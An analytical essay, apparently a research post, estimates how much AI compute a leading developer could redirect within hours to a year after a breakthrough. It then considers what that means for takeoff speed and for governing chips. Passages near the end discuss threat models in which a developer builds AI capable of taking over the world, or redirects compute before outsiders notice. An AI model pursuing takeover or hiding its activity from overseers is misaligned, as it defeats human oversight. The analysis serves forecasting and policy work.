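Anthropic probably had access to Colossus 1's 276,000 H100-equivalents within 26 days. The middle estimate for one month is that about a million H100-equivalents are redirected, equal to nearly four transfers of that size at once. That seems possible if every large cloud company is negotiating at the same time. The estimate jumps between one month and three because of the 90-day notice periods in SpaceX's contracts, though many contracts elsewhere run much longer.

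**Chips outside AI data centers.** If 100 million gaming computers each had a card as fast as an RTX 3080, they would match the peak speed of about 6 million H100s. But Folding@home, the most successful appeal to their owners so far, had about 280,000 GPUs running at its peak, or 0.3 percent of 100 million. Most of the cards also have too little memory for a large model. Even with every input at its high value, this pool contributes 180,000 H100-equivalents, so the estimate would hardly change without it.

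### The result

These are the totals for all four pools, in millions of H100-equivalents. The last column compares the middle value with a stock of 40 million.

| Time | Low | Middle | High | Middle, as share of stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 0.02 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 1% |
| 1 week | 0.1 | 1.8 | 8.7 | 5% |
| 1 month | 0.4 | 3.4 | 16 | 8% |
| 3 months | 0.9 | 5.8 | 24 | 14% |
| 1 year | 2.0 | 9.6 | 28 | 24% |

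The low and high columns are extreme because they set every input to its low or high value at once, whereas some errors would normally cancel out. To allow for this, one can change each input separately and take the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the total. That gives a range of about 1.3 to 5.8 million after a month and 4.5 to 16 million after a year. This method treats the inputs as independent, which isn't quite right, since a very impressive model would raise most of the released shares together.

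In the middle case, the developer's own chips provide 87 percent of the redirected compute after a week and 74 percent after a month, so an observer who looked only at deals between companies would miss most of the redirection in the first weeks. Others' capacity overtakes the developer's own some time after the third month.

These totals can also be expressed as the number of copies of a model that could run at once. Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the world's GB200s and GB300s could have produced at the end of 2025 with Kimi K2.6, an openly available model with a trillion weights. Those chips made up about 40 percent of the chips sold by then, or roughly 8 million H100-equivalents. With requests of 25,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, they could have produced 6 billion tokens a second, or 750 per H100-equivalent. At that rate, the 3.4 million H100-equivalents redirected in a month could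 run about 25 million copies of a similar model, each writing 100 tokens a second. With requests of 128,000 tokens, which are more typical of long tasks for AI agents, they could run only about 2 million. A larger model would reduce both numbers.

### Which assumption matters most?

The amount of compute that could be redirected changes with time. The table shows the total, in millions of H100-equivalents, when one input is set to its low or high value and the others stay at their middle values.

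| Input changed | After 1 week | After 1 month | After 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.4 | 9.6 |
| Speed of moving the developer's own chips | 0.5 to 3.1 | 2.1 to 4.0 | no effect |
| Number of the developer's own chips | 1.2 to 2.4 | 2.4 to 4.4 | 8.4 to 10.9 |
| Share of its own chips that it releases | 1.1 to 2.3 | 2.3 to 4.1 | 8.3 to 10.5 |
| Speed of moving others' capacity | 1.7 to 2.3 | 2.9 to 5.2 | no effect |
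| Share of others' capacity released | 1.7 to 1.9 | 3.0 to 4.0 | 5.5 to 15.7 |
| Efficiency of others' capacity | 1.8 to 1.8 | 3.2 to 3.6 | 7.6 to 11.7 |
| Amount of spare capacity | 1.7 to 1.9 | 3.2 to 3.6 | 9.4 to 10.0 |

In the first week, most of the uncertainty is about how fast the developer redirects its own chips. The company could reduce it by practicing, and an outsider could reduce it by learning how long the company's last few model launches took to reach most of its fleet. After a year, the share of others' capacity that the developer can obtain matters far more than any other input. That input also has the least evidence behind it, so the one-year figure is the weakest of the five.

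If the developer published the weights, as DeepSeek did with R1, the high value for the speed of moving others' capacity would be a better guess. Using that value raises the one-month total from 3.4 million to 5.2 million. The share released would probably also rise, because Chinese data centers could use the model too.

### If training has to come first

All these figures are for finished weights. A new training method adds the length of a training run. Suppose the run takes 10^26 operations and uses 100,000 H100s, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, at 40 percent of peak. The time is

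10^26 / (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days.

Forty percent of peak speed is a good result for a large run. Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15 to 35 percent in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* when they estimate the cost of training on H800s, which have the H100's peak speed but slower links between chips. At 35 percent the run would take 33 days, and at 15 percent it would take 77. Reinforcement learning usually runs at even lower rates. At 10 percent, 10^26 operations would take almost four months.

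Past runs have taken longer than 29 days. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in 2024 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40 percent of peak speed, the run would have used between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.7 × 10^26 operations.

But a model at the frontier may now need much less than that. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude and that many recent gains came from better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

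According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. The post also quotes Kaplan as writing that many of the models used "considerably less". Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, to have used more. So 10^26 operations is a reasonable estimate of the compute used to train a strong model in 2026, though perhaps not the very strongest.

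The number of chips is therefore not the main difficulty for a leading developer. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents is 2 percent of a fleet of 5 million, or 4 percent of the half that does research. The developer could free that many by pausing experiments, without taking any from customers. It could also use more chips to shorten the training run, in theory to three days with a million H100-equivalents. In practice, training is a sequence of steps, and beyond a certain point extra chips let each step process more text but don't improve the model much faster.

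A new method will usually need experiments before anyone trusts it with a large run. Denain and Wu found that final runs accounted for only 10 percent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, 12 percent of Z.ai's and 23 percent of MiniMax's. The rest went to tests, generating data, basic research and models the companies never released. At the same ratios, the work around a new method's final run would cost roughly three to nine times as much as the run itself. That estimate is probably too high for a single method, since much of the spending was on ideas that had nothing to do with the final model.

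The developer that invents the method will have done many of these experiments already. A rival that hears about the method can skip some of them because it knows the method works, but it still has to find out how to use it on its own systems. Denain and Wu therefore expected followers to spend more of their research compute on final runs. MiniMax fits that pattern but Z.ai doesn't, so there is little evidence for or against their expectation.

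In a quick case, the inventor would need about a month, with a few days to clear a cluster and 29 days to train. A slower case would take three and a half months, with a month to clear the cluster and 77 days to train. The results above apply once the training run and the tests after it are finished. The early values might be higher than in the table, because the company can use the wait to sign contracts and warn customers.

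Training could also go much faster if the new method saves compute. A method that needed a tenth as many operations for the same model would cut the 29 days to three, or let a company with 10,000 H100s finish the run in a month.

### Redirection and construction

The compute stock will keep growing while owners redirect it. If it triples every year, it grows by about 9.6 percent a month. At the more recent rate of 2.6-fold a year, it grows by about 8.3 percent a month. A stock of 40 million H100-equivalents would therefore grow by 3.3 to 3.8 million in the first month.

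So in the first month, one developer could redirect about as much compute as the whole world adds. Its own share of the new chips would be much smaller. If its fleet of 5 million chips is growing fourfold a year, it gains about 0.6 million in the first month, 2.1 million in three months and 15 million in a year. The middle estimates for redirection over the same periods are 3.4, 5.8 and 9.6 million. Redirection therefore provides five or six times as much compute as growth in the first month, but growth overtakes it in the second half of the year.

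Another advantage of new chips is that using them doesn't displace existing work. They are also better at inference than their peak speed suggests. Li found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when its peak speed grew 2.6-fold. If that continues, compute from new chips would exceed redirected compute somewhat sooner.

A software advance can do little to speed up this growth in the first few months. The chips that will start work in that time already exist, and most still need to be installed. Server makers have to build them into machines, and data centers have to connect power, cooling and networks. Epoch AI assumes that this takes between 1.5 and six months, usually about three. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it needed about three months from delivery to earning money, and by late that year it had cut this to weeks. Problems with a new generation of chips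 can make the delay much longer. In early 2025, overheating racks held up many GB200s for months after they arrived.

With a delay of three months and a stock growing 2.6-fold a year, about 21 percent of the chips that buyers have received aren't running yet. If 40 million H100-equivalents are running, another 11 million are between the chip designer and a running data center. If the industry could halve the delay, about 5 million of them would start running early, which is more than one developer would redirect in a month. But the delay often comes from a shortage of finished buildings or electric power, which a better model doesn't fix.

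The number of chips sold but not yet running is uncertain because delays vary. In an example from Epoch AI, two-thirds of chips start running a year after they are sold, and the rest start at once. If sales triple every year, 56 percent of the chips sold so far would be running. Assuming a one-year delay for every chip would give an estimate of 33 percent.

OpenAI and Anthropic have been gaining chips faster than the rest of the industry, which could make redirection faster in future. Epoch AI calculates that if two companies with 20 percent of the stock grow a third faster than the total, they will have 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five. More of the world's chips would then be in the pool that can be redirected fastest. If the developer in the middle case controlled 10 million of the 40 million H100-equivalents instead of 5 million, it would redirect 5.8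 million in a month rather than 3.4 million.

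## What would redirection do to the speed of AI takeoff?

Redirection can multiply the compute behind an AI only once, by no more than ordinary growth would in about two years. That would make a takeoff start earlier but not go much faster. Redirection could matter a good deal more if AI systems were already doing most AI research, because extra chips at the start would speed up every later round of improvement. How much more depends on whether additional AI researchers are useful without more compute for experiments, and people who have studied this disagree.

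### A single jump in compute

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If a company with 15 percent obtained all the rest, it would have 6.7 times as much compute as before, and a company with 10 percent would have ten times as much. If the world's AI compute triples every year, a company that keeps its share gets the same increases in 1.7 and 2.1 years, respectively.

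No company is likely to get close to that limit. In the middle case of the timing estimate, the developer's new model is running by the end of the year on about three times as much compute as the developer's own chips contribute, a gain equal to one year of growth.

The jump would also leave the company less room to grow later. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so its share has been rising. A company that already had every chip could grow only as fast as manufacturers made new ones. Epoch AI calculates that to keep growing fourfold a year from then on, the world would have to more than double its spending on chips and data centers every year. With that spending at perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, such increases would be feasible only if AI were already making the whole economy grow much faster.

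A company's compute for a single purpose can grow faster than its total compute, because the company can move chips from other uses. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that each further tenfold increase in compute adds a year to the time it takes to build. Even so, the leading labs could raise training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their chips. This source of growth runs out once training has most of the chips.

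### What better software adds

A company can run *eR*/*c* copies, so gains from redirection multiply gains from software. If a company triples its usable compute and a software advance cuts the compute per copy to a tenth, it can run 30 times as many copies.

Ordinary software progress is already fast compared with the most that redirection could add. A September 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page found that the cost of a given level of AI performance had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Chips have historically become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, so roughly a tenfold annual gain is left to come from better models, better software and more competitive pricing. If most of that is software, a fixed set of chips gains about as much in a year as a company with 10 percent of the world's chips could gain by taking over all the others.

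The comparison slightly overstates the effect of software because it holds performance fixed. Companies usually use part of the savings for larger models or longer reasoning, so the number of copies of the best model grows more slowly.

### How many copies could a fleet run?

Take a developer with 5 million H100-equivalents that uses half of them for inference. Epoch AI's estimates for Kimi K2.6 imply about 62.5 tokens a second per H100-equivalent on long agent tasks. With a model of that size, a trillion weights, the fleet produces

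2.5 million × 62.5 = 156 million tokens a second.

That is about 1.6 million copies each generating 100 tokens a second, or a total of 13.5 trillion tokens a day. If the developer had 9.6 million usable H100-equivalents, the middle estimate for redirection after a year, it could run 6 million copies. A tenfold software gain would raise that to 60 million.

Converting tokens into workers requires an assumption about how many tokens equal a day of human work. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use a test in which AI models wrote about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, the 1.6 million copies do 27 million researcher-days of work every day. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's inference compute could support between 2 million and 200 million researchers.

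Epoch AI's earlier *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated 7 million, with a 90 percent range from 400,000 to about 300 million. It combined two methods. The first assumes that a person thinks at 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in a working day, which would make OpenAI's daily output equal to that of 80 million people. The second uses the number of tokens GPT-5 needed to do a day's worth of software tasks, between 800,000 and 8 million, which gives 2.4 to 24 million people.

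The number of copies also depends on the type of chip. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) introduced a test of how many coding agents a system can run at a set speed. Nvidia reports that its GB300 racks ran up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as its H200 systems. The newer generation gets nearly twice as much peak speed from each watt, so the gap per H100-equivalent is around tenfold. Nvidia tuned the GB300 setup, whereas Artificial Analysis set up the H200, so better tuning of the H200 might narrow the gap. Still, a fleet of redirected older chips could run far fewer copies than this example suggests.

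The number of copies that a set of chips can run also depends on how fast each copy runs. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, gives an example of 1,000 hypothetical inference chips running a model with 10 trillion weights. The chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. The second option makes each copy 30 times as fast but reduces total output by 93 percent. It might still be better for research in which each step depends on the last.

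The count also doesn't measure quality. Chan and colleagues assume that an expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's models, and point out that a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. Copies of one model would also tend to have the same ideas and miss the same mistakes. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. For now, the figure of millions is a better measure of spare capacity than of available researchers.

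### Can thinking replace experiments?

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, so they need compute as well as time to think. If a company suddenly had a million good AI researchers but no more compute for experiments than before, the researchers could choose experiments more carefully, run them at a smaller scale and stop the hopeless ones early. Economists want to know how much these measures can make up for the lack of extra compute.

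The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily researchers and compute can replace each other. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, companies use *σ* percent more compute per researcher. When *σ* is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and enough research labor can make up for a shortage of compute for experiments. When *σ* is below 1, they are complements, and adding researchers while compute stays fixed can speed up progress only up to a limit.

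Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this into a model of AI improving itself. *A* is the quality of the algorithms, *K* the compute for experiments and *L* the amount of research labor:

d*A*/d*t* = *θA*^*φ* × *F*(*K*, *L*)^*λ*

*F* combines compute and labor into research effort, and *θ* is a constant. If *φ* is below 1, each proportional improvement is harder to find than the last. *λ* is at most 1, and it is lower if researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. Once AI can replace human researchers, *L* is the number of humans plus the number of AI copies. The number of copies rises in proportion to *A*, so better algorithms add researchers, who then improve the algorithms further.

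Whitfill and Wu ask when this loop leads to explosive growth with compute held fixed. The answer depends on *σ*, where *γ* is the weight of compute in research effort:

| Elasticity | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| *σ* below 1 | *φ* > 1 |
| *σ* equal to 1 | *φ* + (1 − *γ*)*λ* > 1 |
| *σ* above 1 | *φ* + *λ* > 1 |

If *σ* is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort, so growth can accelerate only if ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu think it implausible that ideas do get easier to find, since human researchers alone would then have been enough to set off an explosion. If *σ* is above 1, AI labor only has to grow faster than ideas get harder to find, which is a much easier condition to meet.

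They then tried to estimate *σ* from the staff, wages and compute of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies had responded by using far more of it per employee. This gave a *σ* of 2.58, which makes an explosion plausible.

But perhaps researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, and those had come to require more compute. When Whitfill and Wu measured compute by the number of such experiments it could run, they estimated *σ* at −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If *σ* is zero, a million more researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

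The data can't show which version is right. There were only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. This assumption effectively holds the number of large experiments constant, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. Denain and Wu found that final training runs took only 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, which adds to the doubt, although they defined training more narrowly.

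### Forethought's reply

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) responds to an argument Epoch AI made by analogy with ordinary industry. In US manufacturing, the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital is about 0.7. If AI research were similar, an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would stall before efficiency improved tenfold.

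Forethought works out the ceiling with the same kind of formula, giving compute and labor equal weight:

*F* = (½*K*^*ρ* + ½*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

When *σ* is below 1, *ρ* is negative, so the labor term shrinks toward zero as labor grows. With compute fixed at today's level, research can therefore go at most 2^(−1/*ρ*) times as fast as it does today, however much labor is added.

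| *σ* | *ρ* | Maximum pace, relative to today |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 6 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32 |
| 0.87 | −0.15 | 102 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 0 | No limit |

Forethought finds the low ceilings hard to believe. A ceiling of six would mean that trillions of superintelligent researchers, given all of today's compute, could make software improve only six times as fast. The manufacturing figures come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The figures also describe what happens when a factory hires more workers, not smarter or faster ones. And researchers need only one approach to succeed, such as running small experiments, designing experiments better, or finding a method that requires few experiments.

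Forethought also argues that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed fleet can run more of them. This doesn't help if the experiments have to be close to the size of the largest training runs, which grow too. But those runs have grown much faster than the world's compute for ten years, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. This is probably Forethought's best argument, but it isn't conclusive, because the number of researchers rose over the same period and may have hidden the effect of having fewer such experiments.

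The equal weights are also questionable. If compute had a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.5, the ceiling at *ρ* = −0.4 would be 56 rather than 6. So even an accurate value of *σ* wouldn't be enough to determine the ceiling.

Forethought's best guess is that *ρ* lies between −0.2 and 0. In that range, compute would do little to slow an explosion until AI labor had grown about 100,000-fold. Forethought gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute will rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

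*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* gives a different argument for a high ceiling. It compares a normal AI company with one that has fewer and weaker researchers and only a week to use a year's worth of compute. The slow company would presumably make much less progress. An automated company with 50 times as much working time as the normal one, 50 times as many staff and only world-class researchers should then be much faster than the normal one, and the post's best guess is about 20-fold. The argument's weak point is that the slow company does badly partly because today's methods suit today's mix of people and chips. If the field had always had so little time, researchers would have learned to train models in a day.

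### Dividing the chips

An AI model that does research runs on the same chips that its experiments need. Suppose a company has 1 million H100-equivalents for research and the model from the copy-count example. If it uses 60 percent of them to run the model, it can run 375,000 copies and has 400,000 H100-equivalents left for experiments, or about one per copy. If it uses 7 percent, it can run 44,000 copies, with about 21 per copy left for experiments. A company with the same chips and 2,500 human researchers would have 400 per researcher for experiments.

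The best division of research chips between running AI researchers and running experiments depends on *σ*. Greenblatt and Mallen guess that AI researchers would work about 2.5 times slower with a tenth of the compute. If *σ* is 1, this gives compute an exponent of 0.4 and labor 0.6, and a company with fully automated research would do best to use 60 percent of its research chips to run researchers. If *σ* is instead 0.71, compute and labor have equal weights, and the whole fleet could run 10,000 times as much labor as the company's human staff supply, the best share falls to about 7 percent. It keeps falling as the software improves, because experiments stay scarce while researchers become abundant.

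Dean's forecast is close to the second case. He wrote it for AI 2027, a scenario in which a leading company automates AI research during 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. It divides the company's compute as follows:

| Use | 2024 | 2026 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 35% |
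| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 4% |

Dean allocates 6 percent of compute to running AI researchers because a larger share would leave too much labor and too little compute for experiments. In late 2027, that 6 percent is about a million H100-equivalents, which run 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second each.

The company's average fleet grows from 4 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 15 million in late 2027. Compute for experiments rises about 22-fold, because the fleet grows 3.75-fold and the share used for experiments grows nearly sixfold. Most of this redirection would cause little disruption. Customers' share falls by more than half, but the compute serving them still rises from about 1.1 million H100-equivalents to 2 million. The company only has to send most of its new chips to research, much as Microsoft already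 directs new chips to its own products.

Dean's hardware figures have held up well so far. He predicted a world stock of 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, which matches the middle estimate used for the timing calculation. The training runs he predicted look too large. He expected the leading company's model of early 2026 to take 4 × 10^27 operations, but Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models are below 10^26. If other leading companies are similar, they have more chips for experiments and other uses than Dean expected, and would gain less by moving chips out of training.

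### What extra chips do once AI improves itself

Chan and colleagues concluded in a September 2026 paper that a software-driven explosion is possible but uncertain. The group includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and several universities, and one from Forethought. Anthropic has reported that AI completed 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 percent in March.

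Their calculation uses the returns to research effort, *r*, which is *λ*/(1 − *φ*) in Whitfill and Wu's notation. If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates once AI does all the research. Existing estimates of *r* for three fields of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9. With the average values, each doubling of software quality takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress reaches ten times today's speed after about 17 months.

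This leaves out limits on compute and data, and its *λ* of 1.40 looks too high, since it would mean that doubling the number of researchers raises the pace 2.6-fold. *λ* probably came out high because compute was growing at the same time as the number of researchers, which Chan and colleagues acknowledge could inflate *r*. If *λ* were 1 and *r* stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months.

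In this model, a one-time gain in compute has a lasting effect. If redirection tripled the number of AI researchers at the start and *λ* were 1, every doubling would take a third as long, and the 23 months would become about eight. If the company needed three months to get the chips, the speed-up would still take only about ten months, so a short delay would reduce the gain only slightly. If *r* were below 1, the pace would still triple at first but then slow as ideas became harder to find.

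If experiments are the bottleneck, the company also needs three times as much compute for them, and chips from outside become more valuable. The arguments about *σ* hold compute fixed, but redirection is the fastest way to add more. If researchers and experiment compute are complements, tripling both triples research effort, whereas tripling only the researchers may barely increase it. Even scattered chips would help, because they could take over customers' requests and free up clusters better suited to experiments.

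*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) distinguishes the speed of AI progress from its tendency to drive further progress. It measures that tendency with a reproduction number, an idea taken from the study of epidemics. An improvement in AI makes later research more productive, but some of the gain is lost in testing and deployment, and further progress gets harder. If the remaining gain outweighs the added difficulty, the reproduction number is above 1 and improvements compound. In the paper's basic model, more compute speeds everything up without moving this number across 1.

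The length of the development cycle also limits takeoff speed. With a reproduction number of 2 and a six-month cycle, an initial improvement can grow at most fourfold a year, however many chips the company has. Moving chips to the new model is one part of that cycle. For new weights on a company's own chips, this takes days or weeks, which is a small part of a six-month cycle but would be a serious delay in a one-month cycle.

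Burtsev also considers what happens when software advances faster than hardware. He defines headroom as the compute available when the software first reaches human level, divided by the compute needed to run it. In his example, superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as human-level AI. With a headroom of 8, hardware never delays progress. With 2, it causes a delay between human level and superintelligence, and with 0.75 there is at first too little compute to run even human-level AI. A company that tripled its compute through redirection would go from 0.75 to 2.25, so it could run the first human-level system at once but would probably still have to wait for more compute before reaching superintelligence. Burtsev chose these numbers for illustration, and he assumed that compute grows by only about 28 percent a year, which is far below the current rate.

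### What each side expects from redirection

Greenblatt and Mallen think existing chips and their normal growth will probably be enough for a leading developer to build AI capable of taking over the world. If AI that beats the top human experts arrives before 2040, they give a 75 percent chance that a leading developer could do this before using AI to increase chip production more than tenfold beyond the existing trend, and about a 60 percent chance that one does. One route they describe is redirection, in which a developer impresses investors and buys up a lot of existing compute. A developer could also find a large algorithmic advance, or automate its research and need few extra chips.

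*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a broader case for a fast takeoff. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the cognitive work AI can do grows more than 500 times as fast. Once the two are similar in size, total research effort should start to grow at close to the AI rate.

On this view, the important redirection happens inside one company. The company moves chips from customers and training runs to AI research soon after it automates that research, perhaps before outsiders know that it has. The market for rented chips might show little sign of the shift. Outside chips would help most in the first months. After that, better software would matter far more than doubling the company's chips again.

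Those who expect compute to limit progress predict a more visible scramble for chips. One participant in the discussion of Greenblatt and Mallen's post argued that AI has always advanced by scaling up chips, spending and algorithms together, and saw no reason for algorithms to start advancing rapidly on their own. If so, a company that automated its research would soon have more good ideas than it could test. It would bid for large, well-connected clusters and use less of its compute to serve customers so that it could run more experiments. Each added block of chips would speed up research roughly in proportion, until the company had no more chips to redirect and had to wait for new ones.

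Others expect slow adoption to cause the delay. Chan and colleagues note that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much at first, because laboratory experiments, supply chains and regulatory approval all take time. Epoch AI's 7 million digital workers would add less than 1% to the world workforce. If businesses took years to reorganize around a better model, they would have little reason to give up the chips that run their current systems. A developer could still redirect its own chips within weeks, but it would get far fewer from anyone else.

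## What does redirection mean for governing compute?

Governments have better tools for controlling who buys new AI chips than what owners do with the chips they have, but a software advance would take effect on installed chips first. In the middle estimate, a leading developer has a new model running on almost 2 million H100-equivalents within a week, which is faster than most governments can write or change a rule. Rules on the use of installed chips could work in time only if monitoring were already in place.

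### Why regulators look at chips

Compute governance means using control or knowledge of AI chips to regulate AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues for it on four grounds. Large clusters are detectable because they fill big buildings and use as much electricity as a town. Chips are excludable because a government can stop someone from getting a physical object, whereas anyone with a file of weights can copy it. Chips are also easy to count, and very few companies make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print their finest patterns.

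Most of these advantages concern where chips are and who has them, so they help less with redirection, which may change neither. Satellite images of Colossus 1 showed no major change around the time Anthropic took it over, and a count of chips stays the same when their owner switches them from answering customers' requests to AI research.

### How fast can the rules respond?

Export controls apply to new shipments of chips. The United States announced broad controls on AI chip exports to China on October 7, 2022, and the main chip rules took effect two weeks later. Nvidia then designed the H800 for China to comply with the rules. The US banned H800 exports to China in October 2023, but Chinese companies kept the ones they had already bought, including those DeepSeek used for V3 and R1.

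Controlling new chips matters more as time passes. In the middle case, a leading developer redirects 3.4 million H100-equivalents in the first month and receives about 0.6 million new ones, so halting deliveries would remove only about 15 percent of the total. After a year, it has redirected 9.6 million and received 15 million, so the same halt would remove about 60 percent. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) lists three bills that Anthropic's Dario Amodei supports: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. These bills deal mainly with exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, and would do little about the chips in American data centers.

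Other measures reach installed chips:

| Measure | What it covers | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | New chips going abroad | Weeks to months for a new rule |
| Reporting thresholds | Large training runs | About two weeks in the EU, if the rule already exists |
| Customer checks by clouds | Chips that change users | Before the lease starts, if the rule already exists |
| Emergency powers | Potentially any chips | Days to weeks |
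| New legislation | Any chips | Usually a year or more |

The European Union requires developers to notify it within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, 10^25 operations of training. The notice can arrive during training, before the developer has any finished weights to put on its other chips. This requirement is one of the few existing measures that could take effect before redirection starts.

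Cloud companies can check customers before renting them chips. The US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that they verify foreign customers' identities and report large training runs. Checks like these would be most useful against a small company with a breakthrough, which would have to rent nearly all its compute. They would be less useful against a big developer, which already owns or rents most of the chips it would redirect in the first month and can usually choose what to run on them.

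A US president can sign an emergency order in a day, but officials would still have to find out which chips mattered, decide what to forbid and defend the order in court. Congress is slower than the president. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as very slow compared with AI. In the four years he looks back on, AI went from hardly being able to program to doing most of the programming at the leading companies.

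Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges. Their suggestions include standard reports on how far AI has automated AI research, and procedures agreed with data centers for pausing particular research jobs. They also warn that a government could use such powers to slow every company except one it favors.

### What a training threshold misses

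President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, uses the same threshold to define a frontier model. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than that, so a rule with this threshold would miss them. A law can set a lower threshold, but it would then cover more and more ordinary models, and the threshold would need to keep falling as methods improved.

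The disclosure also affects plans for international agreements. The forum user backslashN points to Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Under Plan A, governments could let developers publish better algorithms because inspectors would watch every cluster big enough to use them. A run of 10^26 operations takes 100,000 H100s about 29 days. If a new method cut the number of operations needed tenfold, 10,000 H100s could finish in the same time, and renting that many H200s for 29 days at late November's price would cost about $45 million. Inspectors would then have to watch far more clusters, or the algorithms would have to stay secret.

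Training thresholds also don't count inference. Suppose a developer trains a model with slightly less than 10^26 operations, then redirects 3.4 million H100-equivalents to running it. Even at 10 percent of peak speed, those chips would do almost 9 × 10^26 operations in 30 days, none of which would count toward the threshold. A more efficient inference method could multiply the number of copies those chips can run tenfold, possibly without any training.

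One option is to base the rules on what a model can do. Amodei wants the government to be able to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Such rules would cover a dangerous model however little compute it took, but someone has to test the model first, and a test may miss abilities that appear only with more time, better tools or many copies working together.

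Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limiting pretraining loss, which developers can do earlier. Pretraining loss, often expressed as perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text. Better algorithms and more compute both reduce it, so a limit on loss would catch a software advance in pretraining that a compute threshold missed. It wouldn't catch another advance in reinforcement learning like o1, because, as Kaplan notes, loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support such limits as one part of a larger set of rules. They think developers could manipulate loss, but less easily than a written safety argument. Pachocki acknowledged that loss is difficult to compare across companies.

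Another option is to regulate companies. SB 53 already places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A rule that applied to everything a large developer did would cover Anthropic's small training runs and inference as well as its biggest models. It would miss a small team with a method like the one Byrnes expects, but that team would soon need a lot of chips to run many copies, and cloud providers' customer checks might then catch it.

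Each of these rules has a different gap, so it makes sense to combine them. A compute threshold can't be the only filter, but it is still useful as a simple first one because it applies before training ends and requires no judgment about what a model can do.

### Would a pause build up an overhang?

People who oppose a pause in AI development often argue that it would create a compute overhang. The argument has several premises:

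1. During a pause on training stronger models, companies keep installing chips.
2. Researchers keep finding better methods.
3. When the pause ends, companies can quickly use the extra chips and methods for training.
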